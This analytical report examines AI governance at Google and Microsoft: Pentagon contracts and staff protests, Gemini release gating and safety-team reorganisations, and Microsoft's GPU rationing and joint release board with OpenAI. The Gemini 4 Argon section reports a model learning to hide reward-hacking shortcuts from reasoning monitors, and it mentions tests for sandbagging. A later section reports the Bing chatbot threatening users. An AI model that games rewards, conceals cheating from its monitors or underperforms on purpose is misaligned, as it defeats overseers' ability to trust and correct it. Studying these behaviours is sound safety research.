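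Google Cloud still sold to military customers. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus. The 2018 wording arguably allowed such sales, because a general-purpose cloud service isn't built to injure anyone, however customers use it.

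### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, publicly supported the change by co-writing the announcement. Turner argues that the change contradicts Hassabis's later remark that nothing about the principles had changed. The remark is partly defensible because the 2018 principles already required benefits to substantially outweigh any material risk of harm. But they also prohibited some uses regardless of their benefits, and Google deleted those prohibitions.

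In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The American Conservative reported that in September the Pentagon's logistics agency signed a $48 million contract for cloud services with Google Public Sector, Google Cloud's government sales arm.

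The order of events suggests that Google dropped its restrictions to make these sales possible, but no public document establishes that motive. Anthropic won the same kind of contract with restrictions on use, so Google may not have needed to drop its own.

### What Google agreed to in April 2026

In January 2026, by Turner's account, the Pentagon went further and gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their AI. Google accepted on April 27 by amending its existing contract, Tom's Hardware reported. Classified networks carry sensitive work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

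The amended contract is not public. The Information first described it, citing one person familiar with the matter, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified terms. People familiar with the terms told the Financial Times (*Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*) that Google's AI is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human control, and that Google cannot veto government decisions. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Google must adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

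The phrase "not intended for" describes what Google expects, and experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful. The Pentagon could therefore make Google switch off a safeguard that DeepMind's safety staff had built.

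Turner also thinks the contract weakens protection against a model that deceives its users. DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on people reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A classified network is cut off from Google, so the military would need its own trained staff to read that reasoning, and Turner expects that by default it won't have them. He is guessing about how the Pentagon will run Gemini, but Google hasn't published an account that would show whether he is right.

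OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same demand with different results.

| Company | Reported terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Any lawful purpose; limits stated as intentions; must adjust safety settings on request | Staff protests and resignations |
| OpenAI | Any lawful use; apparently a binding limit on some domestic surveillance; says it keeps "full discretion" over safety mechanisms | Customer boycotts; Sam Altman apologised and promised to renegotiate parts |
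| Anthropic | Refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons | The government ordered agencies to stop using its products |

Bullock warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undo its assurances. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one released document contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the request was a draft clause it had rejected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

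In late February President Trump responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering federal agencies to end their dealings with the company. The defence secretary labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which also threatened its sales to military contractors. A federal judge blocked the designation, according to Urwin's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (2026). In late April the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the litigation continued.

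Google had turned down some military work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports, citing Bloomberg, that in February Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The review could stop that project because its purpose was clear, but under the April contract Google may never learn about uses it would have wanted to refuse.

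### The case for the contract

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo to staff the next day. He argued that working with governments on national security helps democracies benefit from responsible technology. He wrote that Google had done classified work before, on cyber security, veterans' healthcare and translation for diplomats, and that governments could also run open-source AI on their own systems without asking any company. Walker agreed that AI was "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

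The government argued that a supplier has no right to dictate national policy. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and an army takes a risk if its supplier can withdraw a tool during an operation. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, didn't want the military to rely on one supplier. He therefore had a reason to want a deal with Google even after OpenAI and xAI had signed.

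Supporters can also point out that the contract permits only lawful uses. American law restricts the surveillance of citizens, but legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it, which could amount to mass surveillance. As for weapons, one DeepMind researcher told her that models such as Gemini are too slow and large to run on a drone. He was more worried that the contract would set the terms for more capable later models.

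### Turner's campaign and the staff letters

Turner began in January 2026 by opposing Google's cloud sales to the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers shot dead at least two people. When the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic in February, he shifted his focus to military contracts. He reasoned that Google would tolerate losing 100 ordinary engineers but not Dean, its chief scientist, so he organised a petition asking Dean to intervene. The Financial Times also reported the petition, but the figure of about 250 signatures comes from Turner.

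In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had left Maven.

Turner then wrote a 25-page counterproposal. It would have barred untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body under the chief scientist, with two seats for Cloud, would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed them by at most ten days. Pichai could have overruled the body, but Google would then have had to tell its AI staff.

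Turner says that Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and that more junior colleagues looked at it but the senior staff never replied. Turner has published a version of the proposal, so its contents are known. He is the only source for how Google handled it, and for the assurance he says senior managers gave him that Google wouldn't sign. His view that Dean could have stopped the contract is a judgement. He inferred from the weak terms that Dean hadn't threatened to leave, and he hasn't disclosed what Dean told him when they met. Dean left in August but has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

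Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google could then have walked away. He left on June 9 without another job.

On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to refuse classified work. Published counts range from more than 560 to more than 600 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice-presidents. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total was around 1,000 by early May. The researcher also said that many colleagues hadn't heard of the contract because Google never clearly told them about it, which supports Turner's complaint that he learned of it from a chat group late at night.

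The protest had less effect than the one in 2018. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position, and a former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise.

In October, AI researcher Andreas Kirsch and research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned from DeepMind. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have little visibility into how the Pentagon uses its AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts, including for compliance with its AI principles.

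Liguori also said that her employment contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Such clauses make it hard to judge how common these objections are, because some critics will stay silent. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is now considering amending the clauses.

### The union bid in London

In May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that this was not a vote of all staff. The organisers wanted Google to restore its 2018 commitment, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according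 to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

The talks produced no agreement. On November 12 the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, says about 1,000 staff were covered, while Steinhorn's figure is 1,200. A CWU officer accused management of "box-ticking", and DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

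By December 1 the organisers expected a vote soon, but winning it might not give them a say over military contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that management thinks bargaining covers only matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this view, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The April contract appears to still be in force, since in November the organisers still planned to demand that Google abandon its agreements with the American and Israeli militaries.

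### Government pressure or Cloud's revenue

Google Cloud has an obvious interest in the contract, but the known sums are small. If Google earned the full $200 million over two years, the term of OpenAI's similar contract, Cloud would gain $100 million a year. That is about 0.125% of its revenue, which was running at $80 billion a year in early 2026. The price of the classified extension is unknown, and the extension could lead to larger orders.

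Angering the government could have cost Google far more. If a designation like Anthropic's had driven away customers who provided 2% of Cloud's revenue, Google would have lost $1.6 billion a year, 16 times what the contract might bring in. Turner had warned colleagues that Google was exposed through its many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it.

Companies with very different structures accepted similar terms. Microsoft and Amazon have large cloud divisions, but OpenAI does not, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* also lists Reflection, a start-up. A conflict between cloud and research divisions can't explain why all of these companies signed. Better explanations are government pressure and each company's wish to win business that would otherwise go to its rivals.

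Google sold AI tools to Israel's military and rewrote its principles well before the Pentagon's ultimatum, so pressure over the 2026 contract can't explain those steps. The prospect of government sales is a more likely reason for both. The pressure also doesn't explain why Google apparently accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. Google may have had to concede more because officials remembered Maven, or its leaders may have cared less about the wording than OpenAI's did.

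It is also unclear who inside Google made the decision. Staff appealed to Pichai, and Turner holds him responsible for signing, but no public account describes what Thomas Kurian, the head of Cloud, wanted or what Hassabis advised. If Kurian pressed for the contract over DeepMind's objections, conflict between divisions would be a stronger explanation. If Hassabis supported it, as he had supported the revision in 2025, DeepMind's leaders disagreed with the researchers who objected.

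## Google: who tests Gemini and who decides its release

Google has published more about how it approves a Gemini model than about how it approved the Pentagon contract. Its documents describe the safety tests in detail but give little information about the people who judge the results.

### From a test to an approval

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, contains the company's rules for severe risks. The rules centre on Critical Capability Levels, the danger thresholds that Google tests its models against. A model crosses one threshold if it would help people with modest resources carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on a severe scale. The April revision added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

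A new frontier model normally goes through these steps before Google releases it outside the company:

1. Evaluators run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each threshold. They may give it extra tools and computing time, because users could get more out of the model than a basic test would.
2. If the results pass an alert level, which Google sets to give warning before the model reaches a critical threshold, staff study the risk and plan a response. They consult outside experts if they need to.
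3. If the model has reached a threshold, developers add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and test how easily people can get round them. For a critical threshold, they also write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to release.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Google doesn't release the model.

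The framework's three-sentence section on governance doesn't identify this "function", but other company documents help identify it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's progress report covers the other two bodies.

| Who | Published role | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside and outside Google | Test the model and report the results | No published power to stop it |
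| DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Can stop it |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews ethics and safety assessments; puts safeguards in place | Unclear |
| AGI Futures Council (senior managers and Alphabet directors) | Advises management and the board on long-term risks | Advice only |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai | Run DeepMind and Google | Can stop it, and could probably overrule the forum |

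The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most Gemini models, but Google hasn't confirmed this. It also hasn't published a list of the forum's members, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them are free of pressure to launch.

The standard that the forum applies depends partly on Google's competitors, because Google may consider the safeguards on other public models when it decides how much risk of misuse is acceptable. If an equally capable model with few safeguards is already available, releasing Gemini probably adds little risk, because someone who wants help with a weapon would use the other model. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every lab follows it, the first careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of the problem in the framework, noting that some safeguards do much less for society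 unless the whole industry adopts them.

### The chatbot Google held back

In 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but let only limited groups of outsiders try it. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build it, left that year and co-founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean had told staff Google needed to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more.

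His explanation fits the theory that a large parent company is more careful because it has more to lose. People relied on Google Search for facts, and chatbots then often made facts up. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from search pages with adverts, though it isn't clear how much this influenced the decision.

Nolan recounts that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's success because it feared for its search business. It opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots still made facts up, but waiting had become a greater risk to Google's business. A large company can therefore delay a risky product to protect its main business, but only until a competitor threatens that business.

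### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model and how it was evaluated. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. Google also wouldn't say directly whether it had given the model to American or British government testers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety later.

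Google then published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI, criticised the card's information on safety evaluations as "meager", according to Fortune. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report when it made the final version of the model fully available. Google was in effect treating the March release as a preview, although the public could already use the model.

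The documents were late, but Google may have finished its tests before the launch and written them up afterwards. Isaac and Larter later wrote that DeepMind had worked with the UK AI Security Institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, so British government testers may also have seen this one. But nobody outside could check this when the model came out. The episode is better evidence that Google put the launch ahead of the paperwork than that it skipped any tests.

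Google has since published its documents faster. It released a safety report alongside Gemini 3 in November 2025. *Model cards*, a list by Google DeepMind, dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 19, 2026, the day the model was released.

### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

On the day it released Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google said it expected to release the larger 3.5 Pro model in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August. In July the company was testing the model with partners and planned to launch it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). DeepMind's list of model cards had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon by October 13 but still had none for 3.5 Pro on November 5. Google therefore seems to have moved on to Gemini 4 without releasing 3.5 Pro.

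Most accounts attribute the delay at least partly to the model's coding ability. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* relayed a Bloomberg report, based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees, that coding was among the causes. Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) reported that updating the model's training data hadn't solved the problem. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding.

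The shortage of chips may have contributed. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try changes at the same time. Flash also suited Google's customers, who wanted cheap models they could use heavily. The company's paid interfaces processed about 22 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute in the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first.

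Hsiao (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, reported renewed questions about whether Google's sprawling structure had become a liability. The engineer's account partly supports this concern, since it suggests that the needs of Search distracted the lab from coding. However, a company with a single product can also misjudge which skill will matter next year.

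None of these accounts mentions a failed safety test. Google could have kept one private, but the coding problems are enough to explain the delay, so the delay isn't evidence that the release gate worked. Commercial priorities can delay a flagship model as well as rush it, and any extra time this delay gave safety testers was probably unintended.

Smaller models came out much faster. Google released four versions of Flash between May 19 and September 2. According to their model cards, the third came 23 days after the second, and the fourth 20 days after the third. The framework doesn't require a full assessment of every new version. Google repeats it only if the model has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for release. This avoids a lot of needless testing, but if Google misjudges how much a model has changed, it could release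 one with a dangerous ability.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon

Google published much fuller documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long. It covers the risks that the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks or manipulate people, and that humans could lose control of it. The sections on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each include tests by independent outsiders. Google also examined whether the model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

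Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. This finding matters for release because the framework sets a critical threshold for models that substantially speed up AI progress. Google wrote the report about its own product, so the report's length doesn't prove that the release decision was independent.

The report also includes evidence that training can teach a model to hide its cheating. People can check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. If developers also grade that reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. To estimate this effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

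According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the model to mention cheating less.

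Suppose the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts and the model took 1,000 of them at the start. Of these, 888 appeared in its reasoning and 112 did not. By the end it took 1,260, of which 801 appeared in its reasoning and 459 did not. Someone who read only the reasoning would think cheating had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%.

Publishing this result helps other labs avoid the same problem and reflects well on the company's openness. But the result didn't put a launch at risk, so its publication is weak evidence of whether Google would publish a finding that did.

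### Moving the testers

Google has moved its responsibility teams several times. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, a central unit where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai expected these moves to clarify who was accountable and strengthen the links between models, products and users.

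In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs unit, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarised the Journal's story, which drew on an internal email and message-board discussions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

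Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of the Gemini teams' work, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). They worried that without close contact with Gemini's developers they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. It may have done so to keep the team together, and the refusals are not evidence that it wanted weaker testing.

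Google denied that its safety work would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products". This aim is reasonable because scattered teams can duplicate tests or miss problems that no team covers. But in 2024 Pichai had presented closeness to the models as an advantage, and the new plan gave up some of that closeness.

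The effect on independence is harder to judge. Inside DeepMind, the testers worked for a lab that wanted to release its models. Global affairs has less reason to care about a particular launch date, but it has to defend Google to governments, so it might not welcome a finding that supports stricter regulation. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, had defended the Pentagon contract to staff in April.

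Google had made a similar move in 2022, when it put a review team known as RESIN in the compliance unit of global affairs. RESIN had stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. It is the clearest example at Google of reviewers stopping releases, although most teams didn't have to ask for its advice. The company said the move would centralise oversight. Some members feared that it would skew their work, and Google later split up the team, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. This history gives the staff's fears in 2026 some basis, but it doesn't show that the move caused the split.

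Reports of the 2026 move appeared before it was due to happen, so they can't show how it went. The Argon report came out about six weeks after the planned date and still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including tests by outsiders. So Google hadn't abandoned this testing, but the evaluators may have done much of the work before the move.

A new reporting line changes which managers oversee a team, and usually who sets its budget and priorities. Showing that the move weakened safety would take evidence that the work changed, such as testers getting models later or the forum acting on fewer of their findings. Google doesn't publish figures for either. Even if the figures got worse after September, the cause could be the August leadership change or the rush to release Gemini 4. A model released over the team's objections, or before the team had finished its tests,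 would be much stronger evidence of harm. If the team managed to delay a launch from its new position, that would be good evidence that it had kept its influence.

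## Microsoft: rationing computing power and sharing release approval with OpenAI

Microsoft has described more clearly than Google how it ranks the units that compete for its chips. On its January earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), finance chief Amy Hood told an analyst that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Research and product development come next, and Azure's customers get the remainder. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in a year, and Hood said growth would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

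### What the ranking cost Azure

Companies rarely publish the opportunity cost of their chips. Hood gave Microsoft's as a growth rate, which a later disclosure allows us to convert roughly into dollars. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026) reported that Azure earned $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, up 48%, which implies about $22.4 billion a year earlier. If revenue then reached about $24 billion in the quarter Hood discussed, each percentage point of growth was worth roughly $170 million. Azure therefore gave up about that much in one quarter, or 0.2% of Microsoft's revenue. The true figure could be several times larger, because Hood's "over 40" is only a minimum.

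This is Azure's loss rather than Microsoft's, since the same GPUs were earning money elsewhere. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told the analyst that he didn't want to "maximize just one business of ours". While chips are scarce, he wants the portfolio with the best lifetime value, which is the profit Microsoft expects from a customer over the whole relationship.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour on an accelerator earns $3 from an Azure customer. The same hour used for Copilot earns only $1 in subscriptions this month, but better answers persuade some users to renew, which adds $4 over the next few years. A manager who looked only at this quarter's revenue would give the hour to Azure, while Nadella would give it to Copilot for the larger total of $5.

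Microsoft faced a similar trade-off with GitHub Copilot. Until June 2026, its prices didn't closely follow usage, so heavy users used more computing power without paying much more. In April, Microsoft (2026) told investors that growing use of GitHub Copilot had lowered the profit margin of the segment that included Azure. The margin improved after GitHub Copilot switched to usage-based pricing.

Microsoft's accounts partly support Nadella's policy. In the quarter Hood was discussing, the segment that includes Office and Microsoft 365 Copilot had an operating margin of 60%, compared with 42% for the segment that includes Azure. But much of Office's profit comes from older software that needs few GPUs, so these averages don't show what one more GPU would earn in Copilot.

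Lifetime value is also a forecast. Headquarters has to trust the Copilot team's estimate of future renewals, and that team has an incentive to be optimistic.

### Why research comes before paying customers

Hood had explained research's place in the order for computing power on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call. She said the AI specialists the company had hired needed a lot of it because their work was already improving its products. She thought Azure probably accounted for most of the lost revenue. On the same call, Nadella said Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He added that whenever the company turned down some business, he felt better the next day.

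This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the prediction that long-term research loses its chips before the cloud unit does. Hood was defending research that improves products people already use, and a project with no foreseeable product might still lose its chips to one that will improve Copilot next month.

Microsoft also spreads the cost of shared AI research across its divisions. According to its July call, the segment that includes Windows and Xbox paid part of that cost in the quarter to June 2026, even though the segment's revenue fell 4% and its operating income fell 14%. Researchers therefore don't have to persuade each division to buy their work. Headquarters could pay for safety testing in the same way.

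### How firm the order is

Hood's ranking is not absolute, because it can apply only to chips that Microsoft hasn't already promised to someone. She told another analyst in January that some of the largest customers had bought GPU capacity for the chips' whole useful life. Microsoft can't move those chips to Copilot in a busy month. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion backlog, or $281 billion. Efficiency gains during the quarter had also let Microsoft move some capacity back to Azure.

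Azure's growth has risen on every call since:

| Call in 2026 | Azure's growth from a year earlier | Microsoft's account of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | 39% | Own applications first, then research, then Azure |
| April | 40% | Balancing Azure against applications, research and replacing old servers |
| July | 43% | Efficiency gains gave Azure extra capacity, which it sold quickly |
| October | 48% | More capacity for customers, but demand still exceeded supply |

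The October entry comes from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call. It attributes part of the growth at Foundry, the Azure service through which customers use AI models, to extra capacity Microsoft allocated to those customers. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year.

Customers may now be getting a larger share of the chips, or the same share of a larger total. Microsoft's capital spending rose from $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Azure's growth rates also include revenue from some of Microsoft's own applications, such as the GitHub Copilot usage charges that contributed to the 43%. The figures therefore don't show that Hood has changed the order. When an analyst asked in April for a general rule for dividing new capacity, she said she expected the pressure between Microsoft's own uses and Azure's customers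 to persist.

In October Microsoft made the contest harder to follow by combining Azure and Microsoft 365 into a single reporting segment, Agents and Infra. Investors can now see Azure's revenue in dollars, but they can no longer compare the profit margins of the two old segments.

Nadella wanted to sell computing capacity to a broad range of companies, though he would still accept large orders at the right price. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, quoted him as saying that having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity" is "not a business, as far as I'm concerned". This strategy differs from Google's large sales of chips to Anthropic, but OpenAI's share of the backlog in January suggests that Microsoft had taken much the same risk of relying on one large customer.

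### Where safety work fits

The uses Hood listed in January included replacing old servers but not safety work. Nadella mentioned AI safety on that call as one of the services customers would need when they built AI agents, so in that context it was something for Microsoft to sell.

Safety teams may still get chips despite the omission. About two thirds of the $37.5 billion went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. One per cent of that equipment spending would be about $250 million in a quarter, which would pay for a great deal of safety testing but could still be too small to mention to investors.

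If Microsoft counts safety work as research, that work gets computing power ahead of Azure's customers but competes for it with the training of new models. Microsoft's superintelligence team, which builds those models, was one of the first users of its Maia 200 chips. If safety tests belong to product teams, they share Copilot's high priority, but the manager who wants to launch the product may decide how much testing to do. Ranking requests for computing power by lifetime value would favour tests that help to keep customers over tests that mainly protect people who aren't customers.

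### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft can rank research below its applications partly because OpenAI has done much of the research. Hood said in April that technology from Microsoft's partnerships would be free to the company "for a long time". But when one company builds a model and another uses it in products, they have to agree on who approves its release.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board, with representatives of both companies, to review powerful new OpenAI models before public release. In principle, this let each company stop the other from releasing a model too early.

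In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft told the newspaper that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023, and denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

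Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's second-hand account, especially as it contradicted the company's first statement. The admission doesn't explain why nobody asked the board. The Bing team may have known that it needed approval, or it may have thought that a small experiment didn't count as a release. A clearer rule would fix the problem only if the team misunderstood what counted as a release.

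OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that one director learned of the Indian test from an employee after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when one of them, Helen Toner, asked for the records, she found that it had approved only one.

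The Indian test went ahead without the board's review, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms the board had no real authority over it. Bing, the commercial unit that stood to gain, was trying to take users from Google.

### The Bing launch and the team that closed

Microsoft opened the new Bing chatbot to some of the public on February 7, 2023. Within days it had threatened users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, because long ones were more likely to go wrong.

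Microsoft could have learned of the problem from its test in India. In November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney, the same name that emerged after the launch. Testing a product on a small group can find such faults, but it helps only if the results reach the people who approve the wider release. Microsoft's quick response in February fits the prediction that large companies act on visible product harms, though it came after the harm had become public.

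In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about that reorganisation, a vice-president told staff that Nadella and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

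That remark is unusually direct evidence that commercial pressure affected the team. The final closure is harder to interpret because it came during a round of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft said it was still increasing its overall investment in responsible AI, and it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses. But designers had lost colleagues who helped them apply those rules to product decisions.

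### Microsoft's current rules

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff check the company's most capable models for signs that they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or act autonomously in dangerous ways. Warning signs lead to deeper tests. If the risk is high or critical, Microsoft must reduce it before deployment, or pause if it can't. The executives responsible for AI governance, or people they appoint, make the final decision, so release approval stays inside the company, as it does at Google.

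The framework became more important in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman announced the superintelligence team. Until then, Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI for frontier models. A new agreement with OpenAI in October had left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own, and Nadella told investors that the agreement made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology more certain.

It is unclear whether the joint board still has to approve OpenAI's releases. Even if it does, it was created to review OpenAI's models and wouldn't automatically cover the models Suleyman's team builds or the Anthropic models Microsoft also sells.

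AlphaSense reported that Microsoft wants its own models to approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of their release. This gives Microsoft less reason to rush than a lab trying to be first, and lets it learn from the leaders' mistakes. But its reviewers will often be judging abilities that competitors already sell, and, like Google's reviewers, they may accept more risk as a result.

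### Whether two companies guard a gate better than one

Two sets of reviewers should catch more dangers than one. Suppose each company's reviewers have a 60% chance of noticing that a model is dangerous, and either company can stop the release. If they test independently, the chance that at least one notices is 84%, because both miss the danger only 16% of the time (40% of 40%). If Microsoft's reviewers simply read OpenAI's results, the chance stays close to 60%. A second veto also stops more safe models. If each company wrongly stops 10% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 19%.

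A shared board is also harder to overrule. Google's chief executive could probably overrule the forum that approves Gemini, but neither Nadella nor Altman has authority over the other company's members of a joint board. Two companies can also write their duties into a contract that a court could enforce, which DeepMind's founders struggled to get from their owner. But each company would be reluctant to sue the other, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers.

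The lack of a common boss is a weakness when a team bypasses the board, because OpenAI couldn't discipline the Bing team the way a chief executive can discipline a product team that skips a review. Each company may also assume that the other has done the careful testing. Microsoft knew more about Bing's users and OpenAI knew more about the model, so a thorough review needed both to share what they knew.

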